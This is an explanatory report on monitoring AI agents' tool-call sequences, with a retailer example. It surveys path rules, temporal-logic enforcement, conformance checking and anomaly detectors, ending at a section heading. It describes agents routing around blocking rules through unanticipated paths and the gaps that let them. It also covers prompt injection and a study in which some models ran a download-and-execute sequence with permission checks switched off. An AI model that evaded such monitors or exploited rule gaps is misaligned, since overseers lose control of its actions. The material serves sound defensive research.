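Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public programming interface, through which customers run their own agents. Claude assigned each call to a domain, or marked the domain as impossible to infer, and scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Unlike the classifier in Stein's study, Claude was given the context of use, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far.

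Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce for no more than a few percent each. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records were among the groups with higher risk scores, averaging 4.4, and automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy.

In Stein's count, software and IT made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The studies cover different populations, since Anthropic had only its own customers' traffic, but the spread between the figures is a reason not to treat the supply of tools as a measure of what agents do.

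Anthropic's method has limits that matter more for detection than for describing the market. Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so Claude judged each call without knowing how the whole run developed. The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls. Anthropic excluded groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual use at a single retailer would probably not appear in the results. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy restrictions, but they validated the classifications against internal data where possible.

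For the payment plan, a classifier working this way might label the first four calls "customer service" and the last one "communication", and each label would be defensible. The retailer is better placed than Anthropic because it can join its own calls into runs and classify each run as a whole.

### Combining evidence over a run

The three kinds of evidence look like this for a genuine fraud check and the two credit judgements:

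| Run | Tool labels | Data labels | Text or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fraud check | Identity, payments, messages | Payment history, for fraud checks | The card has several disputed payments |
| Fraud check used to judge solvency | Identity, payments, messages | Payment history, for fraud checks | Two late payments suggest the customer is short of money |
| Payment plan | The same, plus orders and credit | Payment history reaches an offer | Instalments are safer because of the late payments |

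The first two rows differ only in the last column. If the agent words both messages blandly, they differ only in the agent's reasoning. Stated reasons can mislead, so the retailer could also rerun the case several times in a test environment, removing the late payments but keeping any signs of fraud. If the agent then usually accepts the invoice, the late payments probably caused the refusal.

A detector that works during a run has to combine evidence as it arrives. One method multiplies the odds of a domain crossing by the strength of each new signal. Suppose that in runs with a credit judgement, customers ask to pay later four times as often as in other runs, and the agent's reasoning mentions late payments 20 times as often. If the signals are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4 × 20 = 80. Whether that justifies an alert also depends on how rare credit judgements are.

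The calculation goes wrong when the detector counts one fact twice. The call to `read_payment_history` and the data label on the later message both show that the agent read the history. If the detector gave each a weight of four, it would multiply the odds by 16 for a single event. Long conversations make this worse because the same label appears again at every step.

It is often easier to keep a short list of facts about the run and update it after each step. For the retailer, the list might record whether the agent had financial information about the customer, whether it drew a conclusion about their ability to pay, and whether that conclusion affected the outcome. In the payment-plan run, the first fact comes from `read_payment_history`, the second from the agent's reasoning and the third from `offer_payment_plan`. Together they can show a change of domain even if no single step looks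 suspicious. Any other agent that takes on part of the work should also receive the list.

### Turning a legal definition into a test

The list works only if people agree on what counts as a conclusion about ability to pay. The European Commission's draft description, which covers ability and willingness to pay, is clear enough for a lawyer to argue from, but two reviewers could apply it differently to the same conversation. The retailer can turn it into three questions:

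1. Did the agent use information about this person's finances or payment behaviour?
2. Did it conclude anything about whether they could or would pay?
3. Did the conclusion change what it offered, refused or recommended?

Two yeses, to the first and second questions, already match the draft's description fairly closely. The third question helps the retailer decide how urgent the case is. Some borderline cases show where reviewers would need more guidance:

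| What the agent does | Uses financial information | Concludes something about ability or willingness to pay | Changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an invoice because of disputed card payments from a new address | Yes | No, it suspects fraud | Yes |
| Splits €240 into three because the customer says they can pay €80 a month | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Refuses an invoice under a fixed shop rule because the last one is unpaid | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
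| Refuses an invoice because two late payments suggest a shortage of money | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the agent may only be doing arithmetic with the customer's own figure, or it may be accepting that figure as evidence of what they can afford. In the third row, the agent applies a rule that someone else wrote, but the rule uses past behaviour as a sign of future payment. A lawyer should decide such cases once and add the decisions, with reasons, to the reviewers' instructions.

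The retailer can then have two people label the same sample separately. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure when most runs are harmless. Suppose each reviewer flags ten runs out of 100, but they flag only four of the same runs. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither flags, which makes 88%. Two people flagging ten runs each at random would agree on about 82%. The reviewers have achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance:

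(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Stein's validators scored about the same on servers. If the retailer's reviewers score this low, the test probably needs clearer wording or more examples. A classifier trained on their labels would reproduce their confusion, and measuring it against the same labels would be a poor check of its accuracy.

Some legal criteria are hard to treat this way, such as the FDA's condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that language models do not meet this condition. An explanation that a model writes after answering is not a record of how it reached the answer, and a citation to a real source may not support the claim attached to it. Two reviewers could easily agree that an answer contains an explanation and three references, but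 they would have to read the references to find out whether they support the advice.

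## Checking sequences against explicit rules

The retailer can't list every way its agent might assess a customer's credit, but it can describe the type of sequence involved. For example, it could forbid the agent from calling `offer_payment_plan` after `read_payment_history` unless an employee approves. This is a path rule, because whether the next action is allowed depends on the steps already taken. It applies however many other calls come between the two, so it covers 1,714 of the agent's 9,330 possible sequences of up to five calls.

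### Scoring a proposed step

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general framework for such rules. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent with its registered details, *P* is its path so far, and *s*\* is the step it proposes to take. Σ is the shared state, a record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy.

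Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1, but some can return values in between. One of their example policies scores any attempt to send data outside the company according to the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If payment records rank 3 on a sensitivity scale that ends at 4, an external email sent after the agent reads them scores 0.75.

When several policies apply, the software combines their results into one score for the step:

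*v* = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Suppose the support agent has read a payment history and proposes a payment plan. A policy on credit judgements returns 0.6, and a policy on the use of payment data returns 0.3. The combined score is

*v* = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72

The software then lets the step run, pauses it for guidance or human approval, or ends the task, depending on the thresholds the retailer chose.

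Multiplying the two terms assumes that the violations are independent, meaning that learning the step breaks one policy would not change the chance that it breaks the other. Independence is doubtful here because both policies respond to the same late payments. The correct figure would be 0.6 if every breach of the data policy were also a breach of the credit policy, and 0.9 if no step could breach both.

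Small scores from many policies can also combine into a high one. If twenty policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 would block a step that no single policy scored above 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that companies with many policies will need tools that don't yet exist to manage it.

The paper describes calibration as the central open problem. About 70% of steps that score 0.7 should be violations, and checking this requires a large collection of traces labelled by people. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein works, sells a platform based on these ideas and treats the scores as signs of severity instead of probabilities. The paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how many violations the method catches. A retailer could avoid most of these difficulties by using only yes-or-no rules, since the combined score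 is then 1 if the step breaks any rule and 0 otherwise.

### Why a permission list is not enough

In this framework, a permission list is a policy that returns 0 if the proposed tool is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It ignores the path, the arguments and the shared state. Compare two runs in which the agent is about to make an offer:

- `verify_identity`, `read_order`, then `offer_payment_plan`, with the same terms for every customer.
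- `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `read_payment_history`, then `offer_payment_plan`.

The agent and the proposed tool are the same in both runs, so the list must either allow both offers or block both. A path rule can allow the first and block the second because the paths differ.

For most path rules, the software needs only a short list of facts about the run, such as whether an employee has approved an offer. Of the eight example policies Kaptein and colleagues give, five depend on the run. The other three depend only on the agent's registered details or the time of day, so the software can check them before the task starts.

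A few rules require interpretation, such as deciding whether a message judges somebody's solvency. Kaptein and colleagues would let a language model make that judgement as a recorded step, and an ordinary rule could then use the answer. The rule would always return the same verdict for the same recorded answer, but an error by the model would make the verdict wrong.

### Information barriers between agents

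Financial firms use information barriers to keep staff who advise on confidential deals apart from staff who trade. Kaptein and colleagues describe a firm with an agent on each side. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's reply may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent would then hold alongside the restricted data, even though neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it alone.

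Their solution is to have the software store a mark in the shared state when an agent reads data from one side of the barrier. If a later step involves the other side, the policy returns 1. The check needs the shared state because an agent's own path doesn't include what the other agent has read.

The same method would work for the retailer's two-agent version of the payment plan, in which the accounts agent reads the history and the support agent makes the offer. The call to `read_payment_history` would mark the conversation, and the rule would check for that mark before allowing `offer_payment_plan`.

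The mark has to arrive before the check that relies on it. Kyvvu's platform lets copies of the shared state differ briefly while many agents run at once, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that it may miss some violations as a result. Making every check wait for the latest version would prevent these misses but slow the agents down. The retailer could probably accept a short wait before each payment plan offer, since these offers are rare.

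### A rule in temporal logic

The retailer's rule is still ambiguous in English. It doesn't specify whether an approval given before the agent read the history counts, or whether one approval covers several offers. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Three of its operators are useful here:

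- G φ means that φ holds at this step and every later one.
- F φ means that φ holds at this step or some later one.
- φ W ψ, called "weak until", means that φ holds at every step until ψ does, or to the end if ψ never does.

Let *read* be true at a step where the agent calls `read_payment_history`, *offer* at a step where it calls `offer_payment_plan`, and *approve* at a step that records an employee's approval. The rule becomes

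G (*read* → (¬*offer* W *approve*))

After every read of the payment history, there must be no offer until an approval. The payment-plan run breaks the rule at the third step:

| Step | Call | Reads payment history | No offer from here until approval | Condition inside G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity` | No | False | True |
| 2 | `read_order` | No | False | True |
| 3 | `read_payment_history` | Yes | False | False |
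| 4 | `offer_payment_plan` | No | False | True |
| 5 | `send_message` | No | True | True |

The condition applies only where the agent reads the history, so it holds automatically at the other four steps. G requires it to hold at every step, so the one failure makes the whole formula false. If an employee had approved the plan between steps 3 and 4, the formula would be true.

The formula also settles the ambiguities. An approval doesn't count if it was given before the agent read the history, and one given afterward covers any number of offers until the agent reads the history again. This may allow more offers than the retailer intended.

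AgentLTL's built-in test for a tool call is true if the call appears anywhere in the trace. If this rule used that test, its formula would accept a finished run in which the employee approved the plan after the customer had received it. Whoever writes the rule has to define custom tests that check a single position in the trace, which AgentLTL allows.

Software can enforce the rule during a run because once the agent has made an unapproved offer, nothing it does later can make the formula true. Elkoussy and Perez therefore add each proposed call to the trace so far, check the result, and run the call only if it doesn't make the formula permanently false. This doesn't work for a rule that every payment plan must eventually be followed by a written confirmation, G(*offer* → F *confirm*), because the confirmation could still come at any time before the run ends. Such rules have to be checked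 later, during log review.

### What happens when software enforces the rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, which required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so the models couldn't guess the procedure from the names. Each run's compliance score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

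Without enforcement, scores averaged 0.76 across the seven models. When the software blocked a violating call and warned the model, the average rose to 0.85, although two models did slightly worse. Models could override a warning by immediately repeating the identical call, but they rarely did. When a stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, the average fell to 0.75 and three models scored lower than without enforcement, because stopping the run prevented them from recovering.

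Correct answers were a poor guide to compliance. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. A retailer that checked only whether customers received the right refund could similarly miss calls made in the wrong order.

The same rules can be used in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with half of its reward based on the compliance score. On the full set of tasks, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. Training reduced violations, but enough remained that checking is still worthwhile.

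These results come from artificial tools that never fail and have no side effects. In a real business, blocking the second of two linked payments could leave an account worse off than allowing both. Somebody who knows the procedure also has to write the rules, and the study doesn't measure how often people write them incorrectly.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) tested a path rule in a setting closer to the retailer's. Agents handling simulated bank customers had to verify a customer's identity before changing any record. The researchers enforced this rule in two ways. For one agent, the software controlled the movement between phases such as verification and execution. The other agent could work freely, but the software intercepted every call that would change a record and checked whether the agent had already verified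 the customer.

| Agent | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 4.3% | 46% |
| Phases | 4.4% | 20% |
| Check on each call | 0% | 49% |

The phases failed because the software sometimes misjudged which phase the agent was in and let a change through early. The check on each call stopped every early change, so none of the 467 calls that changed a record ran before verification. The difference in completed tasks between the agent with this check and the one without enforcement could be due to chance. The check more than doubled the cost of a task, from about $0.009 to $0.022, partly because it made some runs longer. Lim and colleagues tested the check with only one model, which received all the documents it needed.

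The study supports applying path rules directly to tool calls. The retailer's approval rule should be just as enforceable because it also depends only on recorded calls. The agent has to wait for an employee's approval, though, whereas it can verify an identity itself. A rule against judging solvency in a message would be weaker because, like the phases, it would depend on software correctly interpreting what the agent was doing.

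### Tools that are harmless alone

Some combinations can be detected before an agent runs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent new abilities. They labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. Combining file reading with sending data out, for example, could let somebody steal data.

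On their own, 651 of the skills matched none of the forbidden combinations. These skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs did match one, which checking each skill separately can't detect.

Most of the matches were false alarms. The software assigned capabilities by searching for certain words and pieces of code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handles credentials. Wang and colleagues had two language models assess a sample of 200 matches, and a person then made the final decision on each. Weighted by how common each combination was, about 18% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). Only 2 of the 20 sampled matches for the most common combination, reading files and sending data out, were real. The person saw the models' answers before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

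The researchers then tested whether models would use a dangerous combination. They gave models pairs of skills that together let them download and run a program, asked them directly to do so, and switched off the usual permission checks. In nine runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight runs and refused in the other.

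A further test suggests that the installed skills had little effect on whether models agreed. Wang and colleagues made the same request to six models from other developers and changed only the skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. The test did not include the Claude models, and the six models tested could only write replies, not run tools. The results still suggest that whether an agent tries something depends on the model and the request, and that its combination of skills determines what it can do.

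The retailer could run a check of this kind whenever somebody connects a new tool, and Wang and colleagues' version takes less than a millisecond. If the retailer had defined "reads financial records and offers credit" as a forbidden combination, it would have received a warning when it connected `offer_payment_plan`, before the agent spoke to a customer. It could then have given that tool to a separate agent with no access to payment histories.

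The ten security combinations in the study would not have produced that warning. The closest one, reading data and sending it out, would instead match `read_payment_history` and `send_message`, two tools that the documented fraud check requires.

### Checking tools first and calls later

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks tools before admitting them and then checks each call during a task. It first collects evidence from a tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a test environment and its source code. Software turns this evidence into short facts, such as "this tool reads database records". A solver then works out what follows from these facts and a set of rules written in answer set programming, a logic language. Each verdict can therefore be traced to the rule that produced it.

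The first stage was tested on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, each of which kept the description of the legitimate tool it was based on. Using all the evidence except the source code, the rules rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. With the source code included, they rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones, because powerful administrative tools contain much of the same code as malicious ones. With or without the source code, no harmless tool was admitted without restrictions.

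One example shows what the second stage adds. An agent has a tool that reads a company database and another that updates projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track work. Both tools pass the first stage because neither one both reads sensitive data and sends data out. The task also permits each call. During the run, the agent reads database records and then updates a GitHub project, and the software blocks the workflow because it meets four conditions:

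1. One call reads sensitive data.
2. Another call updates an external project.
3. The read comes before the update.
4. No exception permits this transfer.

None of these conditions requires the records to appear in the update. The rule would also block an agent that read a customer record and then closed an unrelated GitHub task, unless somebody had written an exception. Data labels could narrow the rule to updates that may draw on the records, though the labels tend to spread to most of an agent's later calls.

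Ravindran and Deochake tested the second stage on 20 scenarios, eight of them multi-step. The rules gave the right verdict in all 20, and so did versions written as ordinary code and as instructions to a language model. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. In a more useful test, they removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary code, which still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones.

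### The rule of 2

A company can also start with a simple rule of thumb about combinations, the "Rule of 2" in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). The rule goes back to a 2021 security rule for web browsers, which several authors have since adapted for agents. The AEPD cites Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* as an example, which applies within a single session.

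The AEPD applies the rule to an agent that answers email. The agent may not read messages from strangers, have free access to sensitive information and act automatically, all at once. The company has to limit one of the three:

- If the agent reads strangers' messages and can access sensitive information, a person must supervise its actions.
- If it can access sensitive information and act automatically, it may work only with information whose integrity and security are guaranteed.
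- If it reads strangers' messages and acts automatically, it must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

The rule is easy to check because the software needs to track only three facts about a session. The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. An attacker who controls the input can do much less if the agent has no private data to reveal or can't act without supervision.

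The retailer's documented workflows already combine all three, so following the rule strictly would mean supervising every refund and fraud check. The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum that covers only cybersecurity. It says data protection requires further checks, such as whether the agent's information is accurate and whether the agent uses more personal data than it needs.

### Narrow rules and broad rules

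All these methods catch only the types of combination that somebody thought of in advance. The retailer's rule covers `offer_payment_plan`, but the agent could read the payment history and then use `send_message` to tell the customer that they may pay the rest next month. This would effectively be a payment plan, but the rule would not flag it. Wang and colleagues report the same limit for their own check, which is complete only for their ten combinations and only if the capability labels are correct.

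Blocking can lead an agent towards such a gap. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto unanticipated paths. For example, if an agent can't call `offer_payment_plan` for a customer who can't pay, it may try to help by sending a message instead. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't deliberately plan around the rules, but call this assumption fragile, especially for an agent that has long-term memory and can see its own scores.

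The retailer could broaden the rule to forbid any message after the agent reads the payment history. That would stop the informal payment plan, and also the invoice refusal in the misused fraud check, which the original rule misses. But it would also stop every genuine fraud check, because the documented workflow ends with a message to the customer. Requiring approval for each message would let genuine checks continue, but an employee would have to read every message to find the few that involve judging someone's ability to pay.

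Kaptein and colleagues make this trade-off explicit. In their framework, a company sets a limit on the expected number of violations and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents within that limit. If its only aim were to avoid violations, its best policy would be to block every task. The retailer could reasonably use the narrow rule to block offers and the broad one only to select messages for review. Neither rule would detect a combination that involves no payment history, such as the four refunds in a row.

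## Finding sequences nobody has described

To find combinations that no rule covers, the retailer must look for runs that differ from what it has described or seen before. Conformance checking measures how far a run departs from a model of the permitted process, while anomaly detectors learn what is usual from past runs and flag the exceptions. Either method can find the payment plan even if nobody at the retailer has thought about credit. Both also flag harmless runs, and few studies test them on new but harmless behaviour.

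### Aligning a run with the documented process

Conformance checking is part of process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from their computer logs. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main techniques. The first derives rules from a process model and checks each run against them. The second replays the run through a diagram of the process and counts the places where a required step is missing. The third, which the paper calls the state of the art, aligns the run with the model.

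An alignment pairs the steps of a run with the steps of the closest permitted sequence. For the payment-plan run, that sequence is the fraud check:

| Run | Fraud check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | `verify_identity` | Match |
| `read_order` | – | Extra step |
| `read_payment_history` | `read_payment_history` | Match |
| `offer_payment_plan` | – | Extra step |
| `send_message` | `send_message` | Match |

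If each extra or missing step counts as one deviation, this alignment has two. Aligning the run with the refund workflow would produce three, because two calls would be extra and `issue_refund` would be missing.

A long run has more chances to deviate than a short one, so the fitness score divides the run's total penalty for deviations by the largest possible penalty. That maximum applies when no steps match, so every step of the run is extra and every step of the shortest permitted path is missing.

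fitness = 1 − alignment cost / (length of the run + length of the shortest permitted path)

The payment-plan run has five calls and the shortest documented workflow has three, so its fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The same calculation gives these results for other runs:

| Run | Calls | Alignment cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fraud check used to judge solvency | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
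| Refund, order read three times | 6 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Payment plan based on ability to pay | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Identity check, then four refunds | 5 | 5 | 0.38 |

The four refunds stand out even though nobody wrote a rule about them. However, the score measures how far a run departs from the model, not how dangerous the run is. The harmless triple read scores almost the same as the credit assessment, so a threshold between them would work only by luck. If the agent had offered the payment plan without reading the order first, the run would have deviated in only one step and scored 0.86, which is closer to the model than the triple read.

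A departure from the designed process can be an improvement. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) points out that companies use conformance checking to find good practices the designers hadn't thought of, as well as inefficiencies and breaches of regulations.

The retailer could make the score reflect risk by giving steps different costs. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines the total as the sum of the costs of the individual steps, which can differ. If an extra look-up cost 0.1 and an extra offer or refund cost 1, the triple read would cost 0.2 and the payment plan 1.1. That gap depends on the retailer's judgement of which tools matter, and somebody has to make that judgement for every tool.

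Rehse and colleagues also describe a fitness score for a whole log, which averages the scores of its sequences, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is a poor way to detect rare events, because a log with 990 perfect refunds and 10 payment plans would still score 0.9975.

They report that companies still make little use of conformance checking, partly because it can need a lot of computation and a process model that may not exist. These are small problems for an agent with two short workflows. A more serious problem for the retailer is that most techniques use only the order of steps, so the misused fraud check scores a perfect 1.

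### Trying it on agents

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner et al., 2026) applied process mining to four agents that took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds in a simulated coffee shop. Eighteen business and IT practitioners used the agents for an hour and produced 371 runs, including failures that the researchers had induced. Conformance checking showed that the order agent did not calculate a total, and that the barista agent skipped its estimate of the preparation time and later remade an item.

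The practitioners were more interested in ordinary variation. When the researchers asked which information was most valuable, 78% chose the view that groups runs by their sequence of steps, and 44% chose compliance. For example, the barista agent handled similar orders differently, estimating the preparation time in 13 runs and skipping the estimate in four, and all of these orders were completed. Vu and colleagues argue that such variation is intrinsic to agents and that companies need a theory of how much is acceptable. The study measured how useful the practitioners found the displays but didn't test whether they made better decisions with them.

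Vu and colleagues assume that each conversation concerns one request, which often isn't true in customer support. Suppose a customer receives a refund and then asks to pay for something else by invoice. The agent correctly follows both documented workflows but verifies the customer's identity only once. If the software treats the conversation as a single run, it finds two extra steps in six calls and gives a fitness of 0.78, the same as for the triple read. The software would have to split the conversation by request before checking it.

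### Mining a model from traces

The simplest process model that software can build from traces is a directly-follows graph. It has a point for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came immediately after the first. Each arrow is labeled with the number of times this happened. The retailer's two documented workflows produce five arrows, including one from `read_order` to `issue_refund`.

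Such a graph also accepts sequences that never appeared in the traces. If the agent reads an order twice while handling a single refund, the graph gains an arrow from `read_order` back to itself and then accepts any number of reads in a row. The retailer would welcome that, but one run with an accidental second refund adds the same kind of arrow to `issue_refund`, and the graph then accepts four refunds in a row. The retailer could delete arrows that occur only once or twice, but this might remove legitimate steps that are rarely needed.

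Tool calls already have names, but an agent's messages are free text, so someone has to turn them into activities first. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, use a language model for this. Their system, AgentEval, has access only to the agent's chat interface and works in four steps:

1. It holds a series of conversations with the agent, usually 12 conversations of up to six turns each.
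2. A language model reads all the conversations and writes a shared vocabulary of activity labels.
3. The model labels each turn with what the user did and what the agent did. Requests for a "reservation code" and a "confirmation number" get the same label.
4. Ordinary software counts which activity follows which and draws the graph.

For an airline's support agent, this produced a graph of 46 activities and 54 transitions. AgentEval then uses the graph to write tests, such as one in which the user withdraws a request just before the agent should ask for confirmation. Lin and colleagues ran such tests, and others that repeat ordinary workflows, on four simulated support agents. They confirmed by hand that 86 test runs revealed real faults. In one, a retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm.

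Aiming each test at a particular point in the graph made the tests more varied. Without this targeting, they covered 2 to 7 fewer distinct situations per agent, out of about 40 to 50, which shows that a mined graph captures useful structure. Lin and colleagues did not use the graph to monitor an agent in service, so the study does not show how often a departure from the graph indicates a problem.

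Whether monitoring detects the misused fraud check would depend largely on how the language model labels the agent's actions. If it labels every refusal of an invoice `decline_invoice`, the run looks like a familiar sequence. If it distinguishes `decline_for_fraud_risk` from `decline_for_ability_to_pay`, the run contains an activity that no documented workflow includes. A model is unlikely to make that distinction without special instructions, so the retailer would have to ask for it, perhaps by supplying its three questions about credit judgements. The reason for the refusal would also have to be evident in the agent's message, because AgentEval labels only visible text.

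*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different order of work for unlabelled runs. Software first groups similar outputs from the same step, and a language model then names each group. A person or another model decides once per group whether the behaviour is desirable. This could save the retailer's staff a lot of reading, but it might group a bland refusal based on solvency with one based on fraud. The method is meant to improve an agent's instructions, and the published experiments didn't test this version because they used runs already marked as successes or failures.

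### When one step really depends on another

An arrow in a directly-follows graph shows only that one call came after another. The agent may have needed the result of the earlier call, or it may have made two unrelated calls in an arbitrary order. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses a stricter test, accepting a dependency only if an argument of the later call contains a value that could have come only from the earlier one.

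In a test on simulated travel conversations, where program code records the true dependencies, 93% of the dependencies the rule reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. These two percentages combine into a score of about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for treating neighbouring calls as dependent.

El Yadouni and Li also compare the arguments of repeated calls to tell noise from structure. If an agent repeats a search with small changes until it succeeds, the earlier attempts are retries and count as noise. If it runs the same search for several songs, the repetition is part of the task. At the retailer, three reads of the same order would be noise, but three reads of different orders would mean the agent was reviewing the customer's purchases.

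The dependency rule would be less helpful with the payment plan. The €80 instalments come from the €240 in the order, so the software might connect the offer with `read_order`. The late payments influenced whether the agent made an offer, but no value from the payment history appears in the offer's arguments. The rule would therefore miss the connection that makes this run a credit assessment.

### Learning what is normal

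Learned anomaly detectors originated in computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest and colleagues monitored system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. They recorded which calls occurred near each other during normal runs of a program, ignoring the calls' arguments. If a later run contained many patterns missing from that record, the program might be under attack.

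The retailer could use a version of this that stores every pair of consecutive tool calls in its documented workflows. It would find three new pairs out of four in the payment-plan run, two out of five in the triple read, and none in the misused fraud check. Longer patterns are more sensitive. If the history already contained a double read, a detector that stored pairs would miss a triple read, but one that stored groups of three would flag it.

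The method suits ordinary programs because their code limits the order of their calls, so the set of normal patterns soon stops growing. An agent has no such limit, so modern detectors are designed to generalise from observed runs.

*TraceAegis* learns stable groups of tool calls from past runs. It splits each run into short units that follow the usual order of the tools. For a patient sent to two medical departments, it creates one unit for each department. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit occurs outside its usual conditions. It needs only the tools' inputs, outputs and order, all of which a gateway can record.

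*TraceAegis* reports tests on two simulated agents, one directing patients to clinics and one handling purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half the abnormal runs were malicious sequences that had not occurred before. The others followed familiar sequences with contents that didn't fit, as when a patient with foot pain is sent to an ear, nose and throat department. For comparison, the same language models judged the runs without a learned profile. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged runs that are abnormal) with recall (the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags):

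| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with profile | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The profile helped every model, although the weakest one remained unreliable. Judging from the clinic scores, the detector flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs when it used DeepSeek-V3. Splitting runs into units mattered most. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's score on the clinic runs fell from 0.965 to 0.756. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 runs whose sequence the testers had altered.

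The check on conditions could help detect the misused fraud check. If the agent had previously refused invoices only after seeing disputed card payments, a refusal after two late payments would not meet the usual condition. The detector could identify this from the payment history and the message, without the agent's reasoning. It would fail if the customer had both disputed and late payments, or if the history already contained refusals for lack of money.

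### What a detector learns from contents

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tests how much attack detection improves when the detector uses the content of tools' inputs and outputs. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks, such as managing calendars and searching databases. It includes 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the tools' inputs, outputs or both.

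Zavrak tried several kinds of classifier on two sets of features. One set contained only the tool names, the length of each response and a number computed from the arguments. The other represented the meaning of the arguments and responses as lists of numbers. The classifiers included neural networks that treat a session as a graph of connected calls and simpler methods that ignore the connections.

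Zavrak measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal session (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). One graph-based network scored 0.640 without the text and 0.917 with it. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 using the text but no graph. XGBoost caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the normal sessions.

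These scores come from a strict test in which no task appeared in both the training and the test data. With an ordinary random split, sessions from the same task can appear in both, and the results looked much better:

| Information used | Random split | No shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and other metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The figures in this table are for another of the graph-based networks. With a random split, the detector could learn which tools belonged to which task and use that as a shortcut. The strict test is closer to the retailer's problem, because an undocumented workflow is a task the detector hasn't seen. A retailer that trained a detector on refunds and tested it on more refunds would learn little about how it handles payment plans.

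Even the strict scores may be too high. All the attacked sessions used one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. The detector also caught only 37% of the attacks that changed nothing except a tool's input, although the test included just 57 of these. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and more varied attacks, no method exceeded 0.784 even with a random split.

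Zavrak's detector evaluates a session after it ends, so it is a form of log review. It would also need the payment histories and messages that the retailer has good reason to delete early.

### Two widely different results

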